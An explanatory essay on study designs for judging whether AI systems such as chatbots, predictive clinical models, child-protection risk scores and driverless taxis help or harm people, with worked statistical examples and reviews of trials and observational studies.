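If nobody can withhold a system such as a chatbot, researchers can randomise encouragement to use it. Everyone remains free to use the chatbot, but a randomly chosen half receives an invitation or a free subscription. A difference in outcomes between the halves then reflects the extra use that the encouragement caused.

The design needs a very large sample because most people ignore the invitation. Suppose the invitation raises chatbot use from 10% to 30%, and using the chatbot halves a person's risk of death from 14 to 7 per 100,000. The death rates would be 13.3 per 100,000 in the uninvited group and 11.9 in the invited group, and detecting the difference would take about 10 million people in each group. The result would apply only to people whose behaviour an invitation can change, who may not be the ones in most danger. The invitation must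 also affect the outcome only by changing chatbot use. An invitation that includes a crisis line number, for example, could prevent deaths among people who never open the chatbot.

Companies can more easily randomise users between two versions of a system. One might respond to a suicidal message with a phone number, and the other offer to connect the user to a counsellor. This is a good way to choose a safeguard, and nobody has to go without the product. But one version can do better than the other even if both do more harm than good, so the result can't support a claim that the chatbot is better than no chatbot. The comparison comes closer to testing that claim if one version declines to discuss the crisis and directs the person to human help.

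### Changing the odds as results arrive

The first ECMO trial for newborns used one form of adaptive randomisation, in which researchers shift the odds towards the treatment that is doing better. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a 1933 proposal to base the odds on the current probability that each treatment is best. Suppose 10 of 100 people in group A and 5 of 100 in group B have had a bad outcome. If neither treatment was favoured at the start, the probability that B is better is now about 90%, and under the simplest rule the next participant has that same chance of getting B.

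Critics say it is unethical to keep giving people A once the trial's own calculations favour B. They also object that people who join early bear more of the risk than people who join late.

London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, replies that the critics treat the odds as one doctor's beliefs. He agrees that a doctor would be wrong to give a patient the option they thought worse, but he asks readers to imagine a health system in which some experts recommend A and others recommend B. As results arrive, some of A's supporters change their minds, while others want more evidence. The odds represent a patient's chance of meeting an expert from each group. He argues that if it is ethical for a patient to receive A from a doctor who recommends it, then a trial may assign A with any probability, as long as informed experts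 still recommend it.

One objection is that somebody could average the experts' opinions and act on the result, which would favour B as soon as the odds moved. London answers that the average isn't anyone's opinion and gives no particular expert a reason to change their practice. Stopping the trial at that point would leave some doctors prescribing A while nobody collected the evidence that might persuade them. He also thinks a community whose members all switch at once is more likely to settle on a wrong answer because of an early fluke. He admits that somebody still has to decide when a shrinking minority no longer counts as reasonable.

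London's argument shows that adaptive randomisation can be ethical, but not that it is useful, a distinction he makes himself. He accepts that with only two groups it is less efficient than keeping the odds equal. It does better with several treatments, a shared control group and outcomes that appear quickly. Statisticians remain divided. Robertson and colleagues quote one who advises "Just Say No" and others who consider some of these designs superior on both statistical and ethical grounds.

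A particular danger is that the people who enrol may change during the trial. In this invented example, A and B are equally good, but people who join later are at lower risk:

| | Bad outcomes with A | Bad outcomes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Early participants (20% risk) | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Late participants (10% risk) | 2 of 20 | 18 of 180 |
| Total | 22 of 120 (18%) | 38 of 280 (14%) |

B looks better overall only because more of its participants joined late. Comparing people who joined at about the same time removes this apparent advantage.

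Adaptive randomisation offers little when an AI system is claimed to prevent deaths over a year, because enrolment may end before there are results to adapt to. It fits better when a company wants to compare five safeguards and can see within days how users respond. The company may then be tempted to adjust the odds of assignment using a surrogate, such as whether users keep chatting, which could quickly steer people towards a version that improves the surrogate without making them safer.

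### Why predictive models need a control group after release

A predictive model can appear less accurate because its warnings help prevent the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a hospital model flags 200 patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. Staff act on the warnings and prevent half of those cases. The records show that only 50 of the 200 deteriorated, so the share of correct warnings seems to have fallen from 50% to 25%. If engineers retrain the model on these records, it will underestimate how likely such patients are to deteriorate without extra care, and it may stop flagging them.

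Engineers update the model as patients and medical practice change, and the model itself changes what happens to patients. A hospital that looks only at its own results after release therefore can't tell whether the model is failing or succeeding.

A control group lets the hospital measure both the model's accuracy and its benefit. The model scores every patient, but staff see the warnings for only a random half. Among 100 flagged patients whose warnings stay hidden, 50 deteriorate, so half of the model's warnings are correct. Among 100 flagged patients whose warnings staff see, 25 deteriorate, so the benefit is 25 fewer deteriorations per 100 flagged patients. A silent trial, in which staff see no warnings, would have measured only the accuracy. Releasing the model for all patients at once would have measured neither.

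This is a strong argument for making a short randomised deployment the default for predictive models and repeating it after major updates. A few weeks may be enough when the outcome is common and quick, and the result arrives while the version is still in use. Short trials will miss rare or slow harms unless researchers pool the results of several. Once experts agree that acting on a model's warnings helps, withholding them for half the patients is no longer acceptable, and any later trial should compare the new version with the old one.

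*AI as an intervention* doubts that even adaptive trials can keep up with AI and suggests "safe micro-randomization", which would mean randomising many small decisions, such as whether to show a particular alert, within safety limits. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* tries to recover a model's true accuracy without randomising anyone, by estimating separately how the model changes treatment and how treatment changes the outcome. The method did very well in simulations, but a hospital doesn't know how its data arose, as the people who wrote the simulations did.

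### A randomised trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a child protection algorithm in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children. Randomising seems infeasible in this field because a social worker who wrongly decides not to investigate a family may leave a child with someone who is hurting them. Fears of racial bias have also led some US states to hold off on algorithms altogether.

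Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers went through new reports of suspected abuse or neglect and chose which families to investigate. They investigated about 30%. For a random set of households, they could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. Workers could ignore the score, and they already had access to nearly all the information behind it. For the other households, they held their usual discussion without the score, so no family lost the normal service.

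A household kept its original assignment if someone reported it again. An earlier trial elsewhere had assigned the tool by day and team, so families who were reported again could end up in the algorithm group. Some families in Colorado also switched groups as their households changed, and workers had the tool available for 80 children in the control group. Workers recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

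The main outcome was an index of hospital visits that can indicate maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs. It was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the algorithm group (*p* = 0.046). For scale, children whom the county removed to foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower in the algorithm group (*p* = 0.068). Dividing 0.05 by the score's 73% usage rate gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations in cases where workers consulted it.

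This is encouraging but not conclusive. The team chose the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, and all six fell, but it hadn't specified how to combine them into an index. The 2026 guidelines suggest a threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims about AI, with a looser one for preregistered trials (those whose plan was public before data collection) that have more than 1,000 people per group. Neither result meets the stricter threshold. Using it in the sample-size formula would replace 7.85 with about 13.3, so a trial would need 70% more people. The stricter threshold is reasonable for claims of benefit, but a regulator shouldn't wait for that much proof before acting on signs of harm.

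Grimon and Mills also checked for spillover, in which the scores draw workers' attention away from control families. If that had happened, control families should have done worse on days when more of the other cases had scores. There was no sign of this, although the estimates were imprecise. In the control group, workers investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. This gap largely vanished when workers could see the score, but the trial included only about 170 Black children. An earlier version of the paper also reported strong evidence that the tool had narrowed gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others. That result came from a software error, and the corrected estimates are compatible with no change.

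No one could have predicted from accuracy figures how the tool helped. Workers seem to have used the score as a quick summary of a family's history, which left them more time to think about what had changed. They didn't investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores. The trial therefore supports giving the score to workers, but it is not direct evidence about letting the score decide alone, which Grimon and Mills could not legally test.

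A later trial reached a partly different result. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a risk score across 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Later reports of maltreatment fell, whereas the Colorado trial had found no clear change. But supervisors in Northampton also placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, and leaving home may by itself reduce the number of reports about a child. An agency considering such a score would want to know how the children in both counties fared several years later.

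## How far observational studies can replace a trial

If nobody can run a trial, or a system is already in general use, researchers usually do an observational study instead. The well-known weakness of these studies is confounding, but researchers also make avoidable design mistakes, such as starting follow-up on different days for the two groups. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, argue that these mistakes sometimes explain more of the disagreement between observational studies and trials than confounding does.

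### Copying the trial that nobody ran

In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then copy each part using existing records. Suppose several hospitals already give adults leaving psychiatric care after a suicide attempt either the hypothetical chatbot or a safety-planning app, and staff and patients choose between them.

| Part of the protocol | The trial researchers would run | How they copy it from records |
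|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults leaving hospital after a suicide attempt who have used neither tool in the past year | Hospital records show the attempt, and account records show no earlier use |
| Strategies compared | Version 4.2 of the chatbot or the safety-planning app, both with usual care | Staff set up one tool or the other on the day the patient left |
| Assignment | By chance | Staff and patients chose, so researchers adjust for recorded differences such as past attempts, diagnosis, age and hospital |
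| Start of follow-up | The day of assignment | The day staff set up the tool, in both groups |
| Outcome | Any suicide attempt within 12 months | Hospital and death records, which researchers search in the same way for both groups |
| Analysis | Compare everyone according to the tool they got | The same, including people who never opened it |

Comparing chatbot users with users of another tool is better than comparing them with people who use nothing, because patients who accept any tool are probably more alike. The study must take its outcomes from hospital and death records, because the chatbot's alerts would reveal suicide attempts among its users that would go unnoticed in the comparison group.

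Researchers can copy every part of a trial's design except random assignment. To adjust for its absence, they commonly estimate each patient's probability of getting the chatbot from their recorded characteristics, then compare patients with similar probabilities. This method can't balance the groups on anything missing from the records.

Mukundan and colleagues use a standard formula to show how a missing variable distorts a result. When researchers compare users with non-users, a simple version is:

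error = effect of the missing trait on risk × (share of users with the trait − share of non-users with it)

In the earlier example of a useless chatbot, isolation raised the yearly risk of a suicide attempt by 5 percentage points, and 20% of users but 70% of non-users were isolated. The error is 5 × (0.2 − 0.7) = −2.5 percentage points, so the chatbot appears to prevent 25 attempts per 1,000 people a year. The error doesn't depend on the size of the study, so a company with 100 million users would get the same wrong answer as one with 100,000, but with a narrower margin of error.

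In 2025 Cashin, Hansford and colleagues published the TARGET statement, a 21-item checklist for reporting these studies, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*. They ask researchers to describe each part of the target trial and how they copied it, state their assumptions about confounding, and show whether other reasonable choices change the result. They also advise against the phrase "emulated trial", which might make readers think the participants were randomised. The checklist covers reporting, not quality, so a badly confounded study could satisfy all 21 items.

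### Users who had to survive to be counted

Starting follow-up on the same day for everyone, and grouping people by what they got that day, prevents an error called immortal time. Suppose 2,000 patients get a chatbot that has no effect. During the year 260 of them attempt suicide, 120 in the first three months and 140 later. An analyst defines a "user" as someone who is still active after three months. For simplicity, assume that everyone who attempts suicide stops using the chatbot, and that half of the 1,880 people who made no attempt in the first three months are still active. If the analyst counts attempts from the day patients left hospital:

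- **Users:** 70 attempts among 940 people (7.4%)
- **Everyone else:** 190 attempts among 1,060 people (17.9%)

Nobody could become a "user" without first going three months without an attempt, so all 120 early attempts fall in the other group. This exaggerates the chatbot's apparent effect, which is to prevent 58% of attempts. A developer makes the same mistake when it counts outcomes from the date people signed up and compares "engaged users" or "people who completed the programme" with everyone else.

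Hansford and colleagues describe a demonstration using the records of ovarian cancer patients. An analysis that contained immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56 for one chemotherapy treatment, as if the treatment nearly halved the rate of bad outcomes. When the researchers copied a trial's design, the ratio was 1.12, compatible with the trial's result.

Sometimes researchers can't tell on the first day which group a patient belongs in. Suppose they want to compare starting the chatbot within 30 days with not starting it. A patient who attempts suicide on day 10, before starting, fits both groups. Researchers can put a copy of each patient's record in each group and stop following a copy when the patient's behaviour no longer fits that group. They then give extra weight to the remaining copies of similar patients. The attempt on day 10 counts in both groups, so it doesn't favour either.

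Mistakes like these are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies published in 2022, 70% of which had at least one bias caused by the study's design.

### How often the results match those of trials

Researchers in the RCT-DUPLICATE project tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using three US databases of insurance and Medicare claims. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results. The researchers followed people from the day they started a drug, tried to balance the comparison groups on more than 100 characteristics, and registered each protocol before comparing outcomes. They chose trials that seemed possible to copy from these records, so the project tested the method under favourable conditions.

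The correlation between the database results and the trial results was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials the team copied most closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The team decided what counted as a close copy after the project had begun, so these results may somewhat exaggerate the gap.

A high correlation doesn't mean that each result is right. If every database study exaggerated the benefit by the same factor, the correlation could still be perfect. A regulator usually has only one study of a system, so it should also look at how far single results can miss. In these four examples, a ratio below 1 favours the drug under test:

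| Trial | Condition | Trial result | Database result before adjustment | Database result after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Adjusting for confounding worked well in the database study that emulated the LEADER trial. In the one that emulated SAVOR-TIMI, it removed only about half of a false benefit, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.86 did not reveal the remaining bias. The database studies also missed the benefit found in the PARADIGM-HF trial and made the drug tested in the IMPACT trial look harmful.

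Agreement was weaker in a larger and more varied collection. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 pairs of observational and trial results from 49 studies. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the observational study most closely copied the trial. The observational studies didn't consistently favour or disfavour the treatments, but 41% of their estimates differed from the trial's by 20% or more. Some of that difference is chance, since trials have margins of error too. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* found a similar pattern across 29 earlier reviews, with little difference on average but wide disagreement between individual studies.

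These figures give regulators a rough idea of how large an observed benefit should be for them to rely on it. In 83% of the pairs, the observational ratio was between 0.70 and 1.43 times the trial's, and in the rest the difference was larger. If an observational study finds that an AI system halves a harm, and its error is within that range, a trial would find a ratio between 0.35 and 0.71, which is still a benefit. If the study finds a 20% fall, the trial's ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.14, so the system might increase the harm.

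This guide probably overstates how reliable observational studies of AI would be. Of the 106 pairs, 99 tested drugs and only 2 tested medical devices. Wang and colleagues excluded behavioural and educational treatments because these are often complex, dependent on context and hard to standardise. Chatbots have the same features. All the observational studies also came after the trials, so the researchers could have known what answer to expect. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first, and those studies markedly overestimated the treatments' effects on deaths.

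Comparing an observational estimate with a trial is a fairer test if the estimate is published before the trial's result is known. Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*, published such an estimate for beta blockers, which doctors often prescribe after a heart attack. Using records of 10,926 Swedish patients, they estimated that 10.2% would die or have another heart attack within five years if prescribed beta blockers, compared with 11.9% if not. But the data were compatible with anything from a reduction of 5.5 percentage points to an increase of 1.9 points with the drugs, partly because only 1,198 patients had gone without them. That range was so wide that few plausible trial results could have contradicted the estimate.

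### Why the hormone therapy studies were wrong

In the 1990s, more than one in four American women took oestrogen, alone or with progestin, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). It relieved menopause symptoms, and many people assumed that it also prevented heart disease. In observational research, the apparent reduction in heart disease was 40% to 50%, according to *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* by Prentice, Langer and colleagues. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that a 1998 analysis that pooled the studies found a smaller reduction, 34%, for the combined pills.

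The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the combined pills or a placebo. In 2002 it reported a 29% higher rate of coronary heart disease in the women assigned to the pills.

In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues reanalysed data from the Nurses' Health Study, one of the main observational studies, and found a problem besides possible confounding by health or wealth. The original analysis had compared women who were already taking hormones with women who weren't. If hormones caused a heart attack soon after a woman started them, she was less likely to be among the current users when the count began. When they compared women who started hormones with women who didn't, they found an increase in risk similar to the trial's.

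Researchers could have found the mistake in the existing data, but they published this correction only after the trial had contradicted the original result. A survey of people who have used a companion app for years has the same weakness, because it leaves out anyone who quit after a bad experience or died.

The trial's result also had limits, because most participants started hormones long after menopause. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* describes later analyses suggesting that the risks may differ for women who start earlier. After the trial, prescriptions fell sharply for women of all ages. In November 2025 the FDA began removing statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the drugs' most prominent warning. A regulator should therefore check which people a study covered, even if it was a large randomised trial.

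### Other ways to build a comparison

Researchers have several other methods for when nobody assigned the system by chance. Each depends on an assumption that the data can't fully prove.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. Suppose suicide attempts fall from 100 to 80 per 100,000 people after a city introduces an AI system for its crisis line. In a similar city without the system, they fall from 90 to 85. Subtracting the second fall from the first gives an estimate of 15 attempts prevented per 100,000 people. The key assumption is that attempts would have fallen by the same amount in both cities without the system. Researchers can check whether the two cities followed the same trend in earlier years, but the trends could still have diverged afterward for a reason other than the system.

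Many AI systems score people and trigger an action at a cut-off. If a hospital phones every patient with a risk score of 80 or more, researchers can estimate the effect of the calls by comparing patients who scored just below 80 with those who scored just above. This is a regression discontinuity design. It is valid only if nothing else relevant changes abruptly at 80. The comparison would be misleading if nurses raised the scores of patients who worried them, or if the same score also triggered a home visit. The result applies to patients near the cut-off and may not hold for those who score 99.

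When only one city adopts a system, there may be no other city similar enough to compare it with. Researchers can instead build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several other cities. For example, a blend of 50% city B, 30% city C and 20% city D might closely match the first city's suicide attempts over the ten years before adoption. Researchers must assume that the blend would have continued to match if the first city hadn't adopted the system. This assumption could be false if a new mental health clinic opened in any of the four cities.

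A negative control tests for hidden differences between groups by comparing them on an outcome that the system can't affect. If chatbot users had half as many suicide attempts as other people but also half as many cases of pneumonia, they were probably healthier to begin with. The method assumes that the system doesn't affect pneumonia and that any differences distorting the suicide comparison would also distort the pneumonia comparison. Similar pneumonia rates would be reassuring, but the groups could still differ in a trait that affects only suicide risk. The RCT-DUPLICATE team checked for bias in a similar way, using outcomes with known answers.

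Researchers can also give everyone the system and compare them with past patients. *Real-World Data and Real-World Evidence in Regulatory Decision Making* notes that studies increasingly draw comparison groups from routine records, especially for serious and rare diseases where randomisation would be unethical or a trial isn't feasible. Strayhorn (2021), in *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials*, proposes a more elaborate version, in which a statistical model predicts what would have happened to each participant without the new treatment. Both versions assume that the records contain the important risk factors and that ordinary care hasn't changed. Those assumptions may not have held for ECMO, because the death rate in old records was probably higher than the rate newborns would have faced without it.

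### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

The E-value is a way to state how much confounding it would take to explain a result. It comes from running Ding and VanderWeele's formula, *a* × *b* ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1), backwards. If *a* (how many times more common a hidden trait is in one group) and *b* (how many times it multiplies the risk) both equal *E*, and the trait explains the whole observed rate ratio, *RR*, then

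*E*² ÷ (2*E* − 1) = *RR*, which gives *E* = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1)).

If the rate ratio is below 1, researchers take its inverse first.

- **Harm falls by half:** *RR* = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so *E* = 2 + √(2 × 1) = 3.41.
- **Harm falls by 20%:** *RR* = 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so *E* = 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) = 1.81.

To explain the halving, a hidden trait would have to be at least 3.41 times as common among non-users and multiply the risk by at least 3.41, after adjustment for everything the researchers measured. To explain the 20% fall, both figures would need to be only 1.81, and loneliness or heavy drinking could plausibly be that strong.

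Researchers should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. If the interval for the halving ran from 0.3 to 0.9, the E-value for 0.9 would be only 1.46. A fairly weak unmeasured confounder could then make the result compatible with no effect.

Critics point out that the E-value is the rate ratio in another form, so a careful study and a careless one get the same E-value if they find the same ratio. There is no general threshold for a good E-value, because 3.41 is reassuring only if no unmeasured risk factor is likely to be that strong. Several weaker risk factors can also combine to explain a result that none of them could explain alone. But the formula assumes the worst case, so a real risk factor often has to be stronger than the E-value to explain the result.

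A more serious limitation is that the E-value, like the formula behind it, covers only confounding. The useless chatbot that appeared to prevent 58% of attempts has an E-value of 4.2, although its whole apparent effect came from immortal time bias. The 50% reduction in heart disease among hormone users has an E-value of 3.41, and that finding was also wrong. The E-value is most useful when a study has a sound design and someone has proposed a specific confounder to compare with the E-value.

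### Should this evidence support approval?

Supporters of observational studies argue that they can answer questions that no one will ever run a trial to answer. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin give the example of Covid-19 vaccines. Manufacturers were unlikely to run large trials comparing one vaccine with another, so researchers used routine records to compare them. The European Medicines Agency and the body that assesses treatments for Britain's National Health Service both endorse the target trial framework.

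Strayhorn adds that trials have serious problems of their own. People who agree to randomisation are often healthier and wealthier than other patients. One depression study had to contact 18,925 people to recruit 140. Participants who know they didn't get the treatment they wanted may do worse out of disappointment, a problem that would be hard to avoid in a chatbot trial. His strongest argument is that if records could have provided a good enough comparison, people who died in a placebo group may have died unnecessarily.

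The opposing view is that observational studies let a sponsor get whatever answer it wants. An analyst must decide who counts as a user, when follow-up starts and which differences to adjust for. In the ovarian cancer example, choices like these changed the ratio from 0.56 to 1.12. Public registration gives less protection than it does for a trial, because the data already exist, so a sponsor can look at the results before registering its plan. Only 17 of the 49 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed had a publicly registered protocol.

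Experts in the method may also have financial interests. Schneeweiss, a leader of RCT-DUPLICATE, disclosed in the TARGET statement, which he helped write, that he advises Aetion and owns shares in it. RCT-DUPLICATE used Aetion's software. His ties to the company don't make the project's results wrong, and the project published its failures along with its successes, but a regulator should know about the ties.

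The sceptics are right about studies that a developer designs, runs and selects alone. Their objection is much weaker when independent researchers fix the protocol before seeing any outcomes, the regulator receives every analysis, and the apparent benefit is large. Supporters can also point to benchmarking, in which researchers first try to reproduce a known trial result from the same records. Before using hospital records to judge a suicide-prevention chatbot, for example, researchers could check whether those records reproduce the disappointing result of the app trial by Bryan and colleagues. If the records made that app look successful, they would be an unreliable basis for judging the chatbot.

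### What is different about AI

Most AI studies lack the detailed records available to drug studies. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the records usually show the date and the diagnosis. People start using a general-purpose chatbot whenever they like, and their reasons may appear only in their messages. Someone might first mention suicide to it during a crisis or months later, when they are recovering. Matthews and colleagues could adjust for about 40 characteristics, including heart rate and blood pressure, but a chatbot company may know little more than a user's age and country.

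Researchers face a similar problem when they study other behaviour that people choose for themselves. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* applies the framework to attendance at religious services, which nobody could ethically assign at random. It states that its assumptions can't be guaranteed and tests how sensitive the results are to them. For a chatbot, researchers may do better to group people by whether they were offered it than by whether they chose to use it. If a health service introduces a chatbot in one region a year earlier than in another, researchers can compare everyone in the two regions, including people who never use it.

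The developer also controls the logs. It decides what counts as a session, how long to keep conversations and what happens to the records of people who delete their accounts. If people delete their accounts after a frightening exchange, the remaining logs will make the chatbot look safer than it is. A regulator could require the developer to give a complete copy of the logs to an independent group, which would link them to hospital and death records and analyse them under strict privacy rules. The developer could comment on the results but not decide whether to publish them.

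Unannounced updates can make it unclear which version of a system a study has tested. Suppose a chatbot reduces suicide attempts by 20% until the end of June, then increases them by 20% after an update. If the number of attempts without the chatbot would have been the same in both periods, a study of the whole year would find no effect, even though the current version is harmful. With a dated record of every change, researchers can analyse the periods separately, but the margin of error is wider because each period includes fewer attempts.

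Companies often release a new version of a chatbot to a small share of users first. If the company picks those users at random and records who got which version, researchers can compare the two versions almost as they would in a trial. They still can't compare either version with having no chatbot.

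## Driverless cars: judging a benefit without a trial

Driverless taxis show how much we can learn about an AI system's safety from good observational evidence. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other US cities. Nobody randomly assigned people or districts to its cars, but Waymo must report its crashes to a federal regulator and chooses to publish its mileage, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities.

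### Why nobody ran a trial before release

Before driverless cars were released, supporters argued for them mainly from the causes of crashes. Human error contributes to more than 90% of crashes, and a computer doesn't get drunk or tired. But in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, estimated that seeing better and never becoming incapacitated would prevent only about a third of these crashes. Settling the disagreement required counting real crashes.

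Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, the 2016 RAND paper, worked out how much driving that would take. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. If a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*rn*). Setting that chance at 5% gives

*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r* = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 1 in 20 chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so a fleet that did so could be judged, with 95% confidence, to be at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles.

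That test is the easiest because it assumes a perfect record. To have an 80% chance of showing that its cars cut deaths by 20%, a company would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same hundred cars. Even if the cars halve deaths, it would need 1.1 billion miles by the same formula. Random assignment wouldn't reduce any of these figures.

So a trial with deaths as the outcome was infeasible before release. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, but showing a 20% reduction in injuries would still take 161 million miles of driving, which is too many for a test fleet but not for a working taxi company. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as evidence arrived. Waymo's expansion from city to city was somewhat like a series of pilots without control groups. Turning it into a stepped-wedge trial, with the order of cities randomized,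 wouldn't have helped much because there were so few cities.

### What 271 million miles show about deaths

Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove 92.1 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

This total is very close to 275 million, but that target applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo vehicles had been in two fatal crashes by then. NBC Bay Area reported that in January 2025 another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind in a fatal multi-car collision in San Francisco. The other crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a law firm's guide, relates Waymo's account that a motorcycle struck the rear corner of its car as the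 car slowed to turn, and a second vehicle then hit the rider. Neither account blames the Waymo, but both crashes belong in the count because figures for human drivers also include crashes that weren't the driver's fault.

Each death makes the target harder to reach. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes judging a fleet with up to ten fatal crashes by the upper confidence limit on its rate, because the bell-curve formulas in earlier estimates are inaccurate for such small numbers. Using an exact limit with RAND's benchmark gives these distances:

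| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence of a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo had driven less than half the distance it would need with two.

The benchmark is also debatable. Driverless Future points out that RAND counted deaths, although one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes raises the first target to 291 million miles. The national figure also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo's taxis drove few or none of these miles. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance. IIHS data for 2021 to 2024 give a higher rate for Waymo's cities, about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles away from freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance.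 Waymo had two, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as those human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time.

Waymo rightly says it hasn't driven far enough to report a separate result for deaths. Nothing in the record suggests that its taxis kill more people than human drivers do, but the record doesn't yet establish that they kill fewer.

Any update to this count must use the same cutoff date for deaths and miles. A third fatal crash, in Dallas in August 2026, falls outside the June total. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car struck a pedestrian and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. In November, a driver who hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix went to hospital in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026).

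### How to build a human benchmark

Injuries are common enough to compare driverless cars with human drivers, if researchers can estimate how many crashes those drivers would have had over the same miles. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its taxis operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways.

They then give more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. If a taxi company does 80% of its driving downtown, its benchmark should be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. If human drivers do only 30% of their driving downtown, the city average is 1.9, and comparing the taxis with that average would make them look worse than they are.

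The benchmark must also count vehicles rather than crashes. When two cars hit each other, police record one crash, but two vehicles have crashed. A taxi company's total goes up whenever one of its vehicles is involved in a crash. Nationally, people have 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the crash rate would set the human benchmark much too low.

Finally, people don't report every crash. Federal estimates suggest that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, while Waymo must report all of its own. Waymo's researchers therefore raise the human rate for injury crashes to 3.77 per million miles, against 0.67 for the taxis. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%, so most of the apparent benefit doesn't depend on it. The researchers make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

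The official mileage figures are annual averages, so researchers still can't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The taxis' mileage comes from Waymo, which would have to overstate it more than fivefold to produce an 82% reduction if the taxis were no safer than human drivers.

### How large the reduction is

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, applied this method to 56.7 million miles driven through January 2025. The taxis had significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment than the human benchmarks. Their rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo.

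The current figures cover nearly five times as many miles. Waymo gives the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, from which the other columns follow:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 19 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 5.5 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 5.6 |

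The result for serious injuries passes the tenfold rule for evidence without randomisation. The other two do not.

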